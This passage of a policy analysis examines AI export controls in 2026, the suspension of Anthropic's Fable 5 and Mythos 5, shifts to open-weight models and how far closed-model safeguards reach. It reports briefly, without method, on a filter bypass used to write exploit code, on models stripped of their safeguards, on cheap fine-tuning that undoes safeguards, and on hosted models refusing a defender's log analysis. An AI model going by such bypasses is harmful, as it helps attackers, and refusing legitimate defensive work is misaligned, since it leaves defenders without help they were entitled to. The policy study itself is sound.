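The November rule also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which ranked the world's countries for access to chips. Close allies would have faced few limits, most developing countries would have had quotas, and countries under arms embargoes would have had almost no access. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Because the quotas never applied,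 they provide no evidence of how such a ranking affects prices.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong filters and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

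The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's filters and use the model to find several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that each could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if its tests are right, the order did little to keep this ability from foreign attackers, who could download Kimi and use it without any filters. The order also denied honest foreign customers a model with strong filters. The government may also have worried about what a better jailbreak would unlock, since the underlying model was much better at hacking than the others.

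The June order used new legal reasoning, treating access through an API as an export that needs a licence. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had not treated the remote use of software as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). By the order's reasoning, Washington could cut off all customers in developing countries from any closed American model. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

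The government began to relent on 26 June, when it let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It released the model generally on 9 July. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the order against Anthropic, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic sends blocked requests to its older Opus 4.8 model.

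The order did not raise the price of cheap AI or reduce its supply. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, and it had been on sale for only three days. The Nairobi firm could have kept using Opus, Haiku or any open-weight model throughout June. Any lasting effect in developing countries would come from fear of another order, perhaps one covering a model that firms already depend on.

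### Whether customers moved to open-weight models

Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that Z.ai launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 one day after the suspension, and that developers and businesses around the world were reconsidering their dependence on American technology. The timing makes the data hard to interpret, because a good new model at about a tenth of Fable 5's price would have attracted customers anyway.

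*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), published on a personal website, tracked each developer's percentage share of input tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change since 9–15 June (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | +6.7 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.5 | +1.6 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3 | 14.3 | 15.1 | +0.8 |
| Google | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.3 | −1.4 |
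| DeepSeek | 28.9 | 24.5 | 22.1 | −2.4 |
| Tencent | 13.6 | 13.2 | 10.6 | −2.6 |
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.6 | −3.1 |
| MiniMax | 12.0 | 15.6 | 11.3 | −4.3 |

The analysis concludes that most of the share Anthropic lost went to GLM. But China's MiniMax, which the American order didn't apply to, lost more than Anthropic after the week of 9–15 June, so GLM could have taken its new business mainly from other Chinese models. The zeros for GLM are also misleading, because an older version was already processing about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2 percent of the total.

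Anthropic's loss of share looks smaller when measured from the week before Fable 5 came out. Its share fell from 19.1 percent that week to 17.6 percent in late June, but total traffic grew by a third, so Anthropic processed about a fifth more tokens. Some of the customers who tried Fable 5 probably just went back to Opus 4.8, which kept them under Anthropic's safeguards.

Vercel is an American company whose AI Gateway connects applications to models. In its first four days, Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). When Fable 5 came back in July after the suspension, its daily volume was almost exactly the same as before, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

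Vercel concludes that "the customers were different", but this doesn't necessarily mean that the early users had left for good. Few teams can have tried Fable 5 in its first few days, so most users in the following month were bound to be new. If 100 teams tried it in June, and all of them came back in July along with 900 others, nine in ten of the July users would be new.

Use of open-weight models kept growing after Fable 5 returned. Their share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 28.4 percent on 24 June to 62 percent on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). But it had already risen from 11 percent in April to 29 percent in June, mostly because of DeepSeek, whose share went from under 1 percent to nearly 23 percent. DeepSeek had announced its permanent 75 percent discount in May, so price explains the start of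 that rise better than the suspension does. New releases also matter, since use of open-weight models on OpenRouter surges after developers test new ones on a large scale, according to the investor Tunguz. Both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out that summer.

Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway rose from 61 percent in June to 65 percent in July, although its share of tokens fell by two points. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's total revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. Anthropic could still have lost many small customers abroad. In the prospectus for its share sale, it warned investors that similar orders could follow and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). That report gives no number of customers lost.

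Firms can also protect themselves without switching models entirely. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, and three in five of its larger customers changed at least a quarter of their model mix in July. The Nairobi firm might send a tenth of its summaries to GLM and keep Claude for the rest, which would still go through Anthropic's filters. If Washington issued another order, the firm would have a tested replacement and could move the remaining requests to it within minutes.

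None of these figures is broken down by country, so they don't show whether foreign customers reacted more strongly than Americans. Anthropic could find out from its own records. Customers everywhere lost Fable 5 on the same day, but only foreign ones had reason to fear that the next order would exclude them and spare their American competitors. If customers in Kenya or India later cut their use of Claude more than similar American firms did, the difference would be a fair estimate of the effect of that fear. Finding out whether they moved to open-weight models and stayed there would require several months of data on the same customers' purchases on a marketplace such as OpenRouter.

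### Countries that closed developers don't serve

AI companies can cut off a country without a government order. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries where they offer their services, and neither list includes China or Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever they operate. A Chinese-owned company in Nairobi may therefore be unable to buy access to Claude, even though Kenyan-owned companies there can.

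These lists shut off supply completely for people who follow the rules. They have probably done more than the June order to send people to Chinese models, as DeepSeek's large shares in Russia, Belarus and Cuba suggest. The lists reflect both American sanctions and the companies' own decisions about risk, so a company can sometimes add a country without any change in the law.

A change in which countries a company serves would provide better evidence than a comparison between countries. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Syria in 2025, when DeepSeek had roughly a quarter of the market there. If OpenAI starts serving Syria and DeepSeek's share then drops sharply there but stays level in Iran, blocked access was the main reason for DeepSeek's earlier share in Syria. If the share barely moves, Syrians are staying with DeepSeek because of habit or something else about it.

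### Promoting American AI abroad

The United States also promotes its AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting American AI in complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and to help buyers with government-backed finance. The programme aims to reduce other countries' reliance on rivals' technology, which puts it in direct competition with Huawei and Alibaba.

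Other American measures work against it. The June order showed foreign customers that Washington could withdraw an American model within hours. The November rule makes chips harder to buy in four large developing countries, though BIS (2026) said in the same announcement that the United States was committed to "the global adoption of American technology". The exemption for American-owned buyers partly reconciles the rule with that commitment by favouring American cloud companies over local ones.

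It is not clear how much computing power or model access the programme has brought to developing countries so far. Governments and companies often announce data centres years before they open, so the number of chips in operation, the price local firms pay to use them, and the models they run would be better measures than the number of signed agreements.

The last of these matters most for safety, because a data centre with Nvidia chips can run Qwen or DeepSeek as easily as an American open-weight model. If American finance makes computing cheaper in Nairobi, it also makes Chinese models cheaper to run there. The programme would bring more use under American companies' safeguards only if customers chose the closed models in the package, and at current prices many would have a reason not to.

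## What restrictions on open-weight models could do

If American finance doesn't win customers away from Chinese open-weight models, Washington could try to restrict the models. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have imposed broad restrictions. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma 2026) explains that every limit Congress has enacted applies to the government's own purchasing. The December 2025 defence budget bill, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. In November 2026, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether it could work. China proposed export controls in October, and public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. The evidence is therefore mostly legal and economic argument, though current prices give some idea of what a firm would pay if certain sellers disappeared.

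### What the law can still reach

US export law mostly stops applying to a model once its weights are public. The export regulations exclude "published" software and technology, meaning anything the public can get without restrictions on sharing it further, such as a file that anyone can download from Hugging Face. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the weights of certain closed models but left out published ones. The Commerce Department judged at the time that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. It has since withdrawn the rule.

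Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Before publication, the developer holds the only copies, so a government can deal with one company. Afterwards, it has to target the sites that distribute the weights, the hosts that run them, the chips they run on, or the buyers.

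A ban on downloading would be harder to defend legally, and Sharma doubts that it would be lawful in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether the US Constitution protects weights as speech. If it does, a law requiring developers to get a licence before publishing weights would also be legally doubtful.

### Limits on developers

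*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the Trump administration's existing framework for AI models a de facto licensing system. As of October, the government had not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Export controls would go further by requiring developers to check who was downloading their models, which Just Security warns would destroy the core of open access.

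A limit on American developers alone would change little for the Nairobi firm, which could keep using Qwen. Sunbird might lose more, because it chose Google's Gemma for tasks that have to run on phones.

The US government can't require a company in Beijing to get a licence before publishing a model, but it can punish the company. According to Sharma, the administration is reportedly considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send American goods or technology to the foreign companies on this Commerce Department list. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table".

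Z.ai is already on the Entity List, and it has kept releasing weights. A joint report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, Homeland Security and the select committee on China (2026), cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A listing can delay the next model by making chips harder to get, but it doesn't stop a firm in Kenya from downloading the current one.

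Financial sanctions would probably affect the firm more. Banks and card companies that deal in dollars might refuse to process its payments to Moonshot, which would cut the firm off from Moonshot's API. The firm could still download the weights for free, but Kimi K3 is far too large to run on its own machines.

### Measures against distillation

Much of the pressure for these measures comes from concern about distillation. The House committees report that, according to federal investigations, major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. One group of the committees' recommendations would penalize this practice.

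*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) describes some of the evidence of distillation. Kimi K3 came close to Fable 5 on important coding benchmarks, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, then accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Kimi K3 has also identified itself as Claude. In agent tasks, the earlier Kimi K2 resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 more closely than Claude models resemble each other. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since a developer can pick up a good deal of Claude's writing just by collecting text from the public web.

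If Washington did manage to stop distillation, the models already on the market would cost the same, but the next Chinese models would be weaker or arrive later. The models the Nairobi firm uses would improve more slowly, and its bill would not rise.

Restrictions could also make closed models harder for honest firms to use. To catch fraudulent accounts, American developers would have to check new customers more strictly and look more closely at unusual use. A new six-person company in Nairobi with a foreign payment card may look more like a fake account than a bank in New York does. If such checks keep honest firms out, those firms would turn to the open-weight models that the policy is meant to weaken.

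### China's own limits

Beijing could restrict the supply of cheap open weights more than Washington can, and it has been considering doing so. In July 2026 officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. According to the Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), such limits would probably raise costs for many businesses. Later that month Xi Jinping called for the encouragement of open source, which some observers took as a decision in favor of openness. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the speech also called for security and controllability, and concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

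The clearest sign so far is the draft of 16 October, which would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of exports that are prohibited or need a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists among the prohibited items core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. The draft would also prohibit exporting technology that generates malicious code and restrict exporting technology that finds software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the best general models as another target.

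AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export rules don't apply to technology that is already public or to access through APIs, websites and apps, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. China would therefore gain a say over the export of new weights, but not over access to models on servers. The American position is almost the reverse. The June order against Anthropic restricted access to models on the company's servers, while US law doesn't restrict published weights.

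Under the draft, the Nairobi firm could keep every Chinese model it has already downloaded and could still buy tokens from DeepSeek. If Beijing refused a licence for some future model, the firm would lose access to other hosts for that model and the price competition they bring. With V4 Flash, for example, the firm's 300 million output tokens a month cost $54 from Doubleword and between $198 and $396 from DeepSeek, depending on the hour, for the same weights. The firm would also be unable to retrain the future model on Kenyan land law, and a cheaper API would not make up for that.

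Kotasthane and colleagues predicted in August that China would begin restrictions around late 2028 and introduce them in stages, perhaps by delaying releases abroad. They expected this to happen once a few Chinese companies dominated at home, foreign users had become dependent, and models had become cheap commodities. The draft appeared ten weeks later and is milder than what they describe, but its emphasis on malicious code suggests that security concerns could bring restrictions sooner than commercial motives would.

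### Download sites and hosts

Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could in principle order it to take down Chinese models. The files would still be available elsewhere, including on ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba. V4 Flash is about 284 gigabytes at one byte per weight and would take a little over six hours to download at 100 megabits per second. For a firm that wants to use the model, downloading a tampered copy is a larger risk than losing access.

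Derivatives would be harder for the site to handle. The House committees note that people can adapt and rename a model without disclosing its origin. An order that covered all derivatives of Chinese models would include versions of Sunflower that Sunbird trained in Uganda from Qwen. But if the order left derivatives out, anyone could get around it by changing a model slightly and renaming it.

Hosts are easier to control because they are identifiable companies with servers and customers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, similarly argues that the firms that provide access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse. The White House has reportedly considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

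The Nairobi firm's bill would depend on which hosts remained. It would stay at $54 as long as one host outside the United States matched Doubleword's price for V4 Flash. If only DeepSeek remained, GPT-6 Luna would be cheaper than DeepSeek, at $150, and the firm might well switch to it. An order against American hosts could therefore bring some customers at the low end of the market under OpenAI's safeguards.

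It would do so less often for stronger models. DeepSeek charges $594 to $1,188 for 300 million output tokens from V4 Pro, while GPT-6.2 Sol costs $3,000. A firm that needed a model this strong would probably buy from DeepSeek directly, which would mean sending its clients' contracts to China.

The government could instead let American hosts keep selling these models if they filter and monitor use. If that added 10 percent to the host's price, the firm's bill would rise from $54 to $59.40. An order based on the model's nationality would rule out this monitoring, because American hosts can't watch for misuse of DeepSeek once they stop serving it.

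Some developers already use licences to restrict the companies that host their models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required very large users only to credit the model, but its licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. The clause doesn't apply to small firms that run the model themselves, though hardly any are able to. Hosts will probably pass on any fee they pay Moonshot through higher token prices. Sharma reports that Moonshot's revenue from its own API has tripled since the release. He adds that Meta's Llama licence also has a restrictive commercial clause.

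### Limits on buyers

The House committees' report of 20 November focuses on American buyers. Its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

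These restrictions would not affect what a Kenyan firm could download or what it paid. They would matter if the firm sold a tool built on Qwen to an American contractor, which might have to ask what model the tool used and then reject it. A Kenyan company with a few American customers might drop Qwen altogether to avoid maintaining two versions of its tool.

The committees also want an American initiative to build open-weight models, because they find that the United States has no competitive alternative at the price and performance the market demands. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Supporting American open models is the most useful proposal for developing countries because it adds a supplier, but it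 would do little for service-side safeguards.

In a letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other technology companies and organisations opposed broad restrictions on open models. They argued that open weights can make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable. The signatories' interests are fairly plain, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run models themselves and Microsoft rents out servers.

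### Release can't be undone

The best argument for restriction is that publication is permanent. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) adds that safety tests lose much of their value once the developer loses control of the model. Testers examine the original model, but people then use versions that others have retrained, merged or connected to tools, and nobody has to test those versions before use.

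Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access rather than closing every model. Small models for learning would stay open to anyone. More capable models, for research and business, would require registration and identity checks that grow stricter with capability. The most capable would run only on controlled servers, for approved organisations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiered release based on risk. Under Toh and Jain's system, the Nairobi firm might have to register for a model that can handle long contracts, but it could probably still get one.

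There is some evidence of harm from open models. The House committees describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But if the attacker reached the model through DeepSeek's API, restricting open weights would have made no difference, though better monitoring by DeepSeek might have helped.

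Because released weights can't be recalled, there is a strong reason to restrict a model before release, but much less reason to do so afterwards. No US action against Hugging Face will recall V4 Flash, for example. The case for restricting a new model also depends on what it adds to those already public. If it is no better at hacking than a model people downloaded last month, withholding it protects nobody. If it is much better, even a few months' delay gives defenders time to use it to find and repair flaws first, as selected security companies could with GLM-5.3.

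The same permanence helps protect users in developing countries from another suspension like the one in June. Toh and Jain list local deployment and independence from a few providers as benefits of open weights, but under their system a regulator in another country could decide which models a Kenyan firm may have.

### Where the users would go

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), a different work from the LessWrong essay of the same title, argues that restriction may move risk rather than reduce it. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will use AI secretly, poorer countries will depend more on foreign clouds, and demand will move to providers outside Western regulation. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs, so for many other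 countries a small downloaded model is one of the few ways to run AI domestically.

The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees used forbidden AI tools. Both cases show that some people evade bans, which doesn't mean that the bans fail. The chip controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead, according to AsiaOne, despite the smuggling. But weights are much easier to copy than chips are to smuggle, so people would evade a ban on weights more often.

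A restriction could lower or raise supervised use, depending on how much hosts filter now. Suppose American hosts handle 50 requests to Chinese models and must stop. Then 30 requests move to closed American models, which are supervised, and 20 move to a foreign host with no filters. If the American hosts had been filtering all 50, supervised use falls from 50 to 30, and Gomes is right. If they had been filtering none, it rises from 0 to 30. Nobody can say which case is closer to the truth without knowing how many hosts filter.

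Gomes also objects that closed models share the weakness. In one experiment, fine-tuning a model on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's API undermined its safeguards and cost less than $0.20. But Toh and Jain point out that a provider can detect such an attack.

Gomes would rather keep weights open and put the safeguards in hardware, using chips that can record and verify what they are running. That would cover downloaded models as well as hosted ones. But it would take years, since existing chips don't have the feature, and small models run on ordinary computers. Gomes also discusses a quicker option, which is to restrict open weights and subsidise access to monitored clouds. For the Nairobi firm, a subsidised host with filters could be cheaper and safer than what it uses now.

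### A limit that binds China too

American restrictions on open-weight models that leave Chinese ones available mostly change who supplies the models. A separate Just Security article predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would push the world towards Chinese models, because many universities, start-ups and governments can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. Someone planning an attack could switch to Chinese models just as easily.

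The table compares the options for a firm like the one in Nairobi. The prices are for 300 million output tokens a month from V4 Flash or a similar model.

| Restriction | What the firm could still download | Who could sell it access | Likely monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything now available | All current hosts | $54 |
| US ban on Chinese models in federal work | Everything now available | All current hosts | $54 |
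| US order to American download sites | The same models, from other sites | All current hosts | $54 |
| US liability for hosting Chinese models | Everything now available | Hosts outside the United States | $54, or $150 with GPT-6 Luna if only DeepSeek remains |
| US limit on American open weights | Chinese and European models | All current hosts | $54 |
| Chinese limit on new weights | Older Chinese models, plus new American and European ones | For new Chinese models, only the developer | $198 to $396, if new models cost what DeepSeek charges for V4 Flash |
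| Limits by both countries | Models already public, and new ones below the limit | For new models above the limit, only the developer | $54 for older models, uncertain for new ones |

Keeping the most capable new models out of public hands would require limits in both the United States and China, and eventually in Europe too. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes France's Mistral as the closest thing to a leading open-weight developer outside those two countries. In September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they have no agreement on weights.

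Summarising contracts doesn't take the most capable model available, so a joint limit might not affect the Nairobi firm at first. The effect would grow as closed models improved and public ones didn't. The firm would then have to choose between an ageing free model and a closed one at whatever price its developer set.

That might still be affordable. If the price of a given level of performance kept falling fivefold a year, a closed model as good as GPT-6 Luna would cost what Doubleword now charges for V4 Flash in about eight months. But under a joint limit, public models would fall further behind each year and put less pressure on closed developers to cut their prices.

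Sharma thinks a country depends on its supplier for the next release, rather than for the weights it already has. A ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is free to choose between suppliers, and Southeast Asia's regional projects have kept that freedom by building on both Chinese and American models. The Nairobi firm could do something similar at little cost by storing the weights it uses, its training data and a set of test contracts, so that it could adapt another model if the Chinese or American government cut off the supply.

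## How far the safety measures of closed models reach

A firm that can switch suppliers when a government cuts it off can also switch when a safety measure gets in its way. Filters sometimes block harmless requests, identity checks take time, and both cost money. If enough users leave for models with weaker safeguards, a measure that works well on one service can increase harm overall.

### When a stricter filter backfires

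For example, using invented numbers, suppose people send 100 harmful requests to protected models, meaning closed models with service-side safeguards, which stop 80 of them. Other models, which rely mostly on refusal training, would stop only 20. The developers of the protected models then add a stricter filter that stops 90 out of 100, but some users switch to the other models as a result.

If 10 of the requests move, the protected models stop 81 of the remaining 90 and the other models stop 2 of the 10 that moved, for a total of 83, slightly better than 80. If 20 move, the protected models stop 72 and the others stop 4, for a total of 76, so the filter has made things worse.

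In general, let e be the share of harmful requests that protected models stop and f the share that other models stop. The new measure raises e by g and drives away a share d of the harmful requests. It helps overall if

(1 − d) × (e + g) + d × f > e

which rearranges to

d < g / (e + g − f)

The numerator is the gain if nobody leaves, and the denominator is the protection lost on each request that moves to a model that stops a share f instead of e + g. With e = 0.8, f = 0.2 and g = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14 percent.

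The smaller the improvement, the fewer harmful requests can move to other models before the benefit is lost. A filter that adds two percentage points instead of ten helps only if fewer than about 3 percent of the harmful requests move. Better safeguards on the other models raise this limit. If those models stopped 60 percent of harmful requests, the ten-point filter could drive away up to a third of them and still help.

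Price alone probably wouldn't drive away 14 percent. If the filter made a protected model 10 percent more expensive, its use would fall by only about 11 percent, even at the elasticity of −1.11 that Demirer and colleagues measured between hosts of identical weights. Lisk's data suggest that far fewer customers switch from closed models to open ones. Wrongly blocked requests may be the bigger problem, because the customer can't get the work done at any price.

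After a break-in, Hugging Face had to switch away from commercial APIs to read the attack logs, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the hosted models had refused the work, so the company used its own copy of GLM-5.2. In this case, the safeguards delayed a defender and sent its work to a model that no provider monitors.

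The calculation needs the share of harmful requests that departing customers take with them, which may be much larger than the share of customers who leave. If a new identity check drives away 5 percent of customers but 30 percent of the harmful requests, the total stopped falls to 69. The calculation also counts an insult and a cyberattack as equal harms, and ignores the legitimate work that filters block. However, some people who leave may stop using AI or move to a model too weak to help them do damage. Nobody seems to have measured e, f or d for any developing country.

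### Accidental harm and deliberate misuse

A single figure for reach can also mislead, because people who are harmed by accident and people who intend harm choose models differently. The table shows another invented market.

| Type of service | Share of use | Harmful requests it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 60% | 90% |
| Open-weight models with filters | 25% | 60% |
| Open-weight models without filters | 15% | 20% |

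If harmful requests are divided among these services in the same proportions as other use, the services together stop 72 percent of them. If a price cut moves ten percentage points of use from the unfiltered models to the closed ones, the figure rises to 79 percent. But if an attacker looks for the weakest safeguards, the services stop only 20 percent of the attacker's requests, both before and after the price cut.

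For accidental harm, the average is the right figure. A parent in Lagos who asks about a child's fever uses whatever app she already has; she isn't looking for a model with weak filters. Cheaper models with safeguards, including free closed plans, can therefore extend protection to people like her. The same is true of a depressed user who might mention suicide or a teenager who might come across sexual content.

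Filters are only part of that protection. They can miss bad medical advice because it resembles good advice, so the parent depends mainly on the model's accuracy in her language. For the teenager, much depends on the firm that built the app. If a homework app uses a closed model through an API, the model's developer normally deals with the firm's account and may not know that the user is 13.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that if even one developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can switch to it from restricted models. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, puts the number of models altered to disable their safeguards at 7,000. Many are probably too weak for serious attacks, but an attacker needs only one capable model and may find it quickly.

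The first calculation also changes if people can try again. Suppose everyone whose request a protected model stops then tries another model, which stops a fifth of these requests. Only 16 of the original 80 stay stopped. If the protected models stop 90 requests instead of 80, 18 stay stopped, so the new filter prevents two more harmful requests rather than ten.

Commey separates sophisticated adversaries, who can steal, copy or find a substitute for a restricted model, from opportunists, who mostly use what is easy to get. Safeguards can keep stopping opportunists even after an equally capable open-weight model appears. Experts can remove the default safeguards on open-weight models, but Commey assumes in the baseline that these safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse. The real figure would be well worth measuring.

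Against sophisticated attackers, safeguards on closed models mainly buy time, roughly the four to eight months by which open-weight models trail. How much the time is worth depends on what defenders do with it. Commey gives a formula for a developer that lets selected defenders use a model before it publishes the weights. The chance that a defender puts protection in place before the attacker gets a substitute and before the head start ends is

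μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ) × τ))

where τ is the length of the head start in years. The rates μ and λ are one divided by the average number of years that the defender and the attacker need.

The lag of open-weight models creates a similar head start if defenders can use the closed model. In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders take about five months on average, and attackers take just over a year to find a substitute by other means. A six-month head start then gives the defender a 60 percent chance. If the defender takes two years on average, the chance falls to 18 percent. A hospital in Nairobi with no security staff is probably closer to the second case, so it gets less protection from the same delay than a large bank does.

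### What providers can't see

Both kinds of harm extend beyond what monitoring covers. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company monitors only its own services for abuse, using automated classifiers, lists of known harmful material and human reviewers.

Developers can't monitor private copies of open-weight models, which makes their reports of misuse hard to interpret. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 600 of them on monitored services, and providers catch and report half of those, or 300 cases. If 200 attempts move from these services to private copies the next year, providers catch 200 of the remaining 400. Reported misuse has fallen by a third, and a developer could easily mistake this for success, although the total number of attempts hasn't changed. Reports from banks, hospitals and other victims would help correct the error, because a victim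 can report an attack without knowing which model the attacker used.

Even when people use a model through a provider, there may be few records to check for misuse. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that sells both open-weight and closed models, doesn't normally store what customers send to the open-weight models it runs on its own servers. When customers use OpenAI's models through DigitalOcean, OpenAI keeps their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs under a zero-retention policy. But to use Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2, customers must agree to have their prompts and answers kept for 30 days for safety reviews. Customers who don't want this can choose an open-weight model from the same catalogue.

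### What hosts do now

The largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, are too big for most firms to run, so hosting companies handle much of their use and could add filters and monitoring.

Hosts that sell the same model can provide different services. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied traffic and prices on AI Ping, a Chinese service that connects customers to 29 hosts, in the last quarter of 2025. Most prices for popular models were within 5 percent of the developer's own price, but speed, reliability and the longest text a model could accept varied widely. Some hosts were slow to respond to fewer than 0.3 percent of requests, and others to nearly 5 percent. Some hosts reported failed requests as successful, which could leave the Nairobi firm with an empty summary and no warning.

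Li and colleagues say that hosts can also differ in their safety layers, but they didn't measure this. Their work for AI Ping also gives them an interest in showing that the choice of host matters, and only about 11 percent of the requests came from outside China. Still, the study suggests a safety problem, because in 77 percent of default configurations the software that chose a host did so mainly on performance. If one host filters and a faster one doesn't, such software could move a firm's requests to the faster host without anyone at the firm noticing.

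Microsoft filters text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm by default on models it hosts, according to its *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, which covers an older version of the service. None of these four categories is specifically about hacking. Microsoft also checks users' prompts for jailbreaks by default. But customers can switch the content filter off, may have to pay extra for it, and don't get it automatically if they connect through certain other APIs.

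Customers of Together AI, another host, had to add filtering themselves. The company's *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023) explains how to check responses from any of more than 100 open-weight models by adding one setting to each request. Together AI later offered a faster filter, VirtueGuard, which customers could add the same way.

Optional filters can prevent much accidental harm, since a firm that makes a health app, for example, has good reason to turn them on. They do almost nothing to stop a customer who wants harmful answers and can leave them off. A host could therefore have a high f for ordinary users and a low f for attackers.

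There seem to be no public figures on what share of hosted use goes through filters, but a test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could send the same harmful and harmless requests to every host of a model and compare the answers. Large differences would probably come from the hosts' filters, because the weights should be the same, although some hosts also compress or alter the models. The five most used model families made up 87 percent of the demand in Li and colleagues' data, so testing a few families would cover most of it. Researchers would also have to include requests in Swahili or Hausa, because filters that work in English may fail in those languages.

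### Ways to extend the reach

Governments, donors and developers could extend protection in several ways. The table compares their likely effects.

| Approach | Accidental harm | Deliberate misuse | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper protected models | Reaches more users | Little effect on people who seek weak safeguards | Developers, governments or donors |
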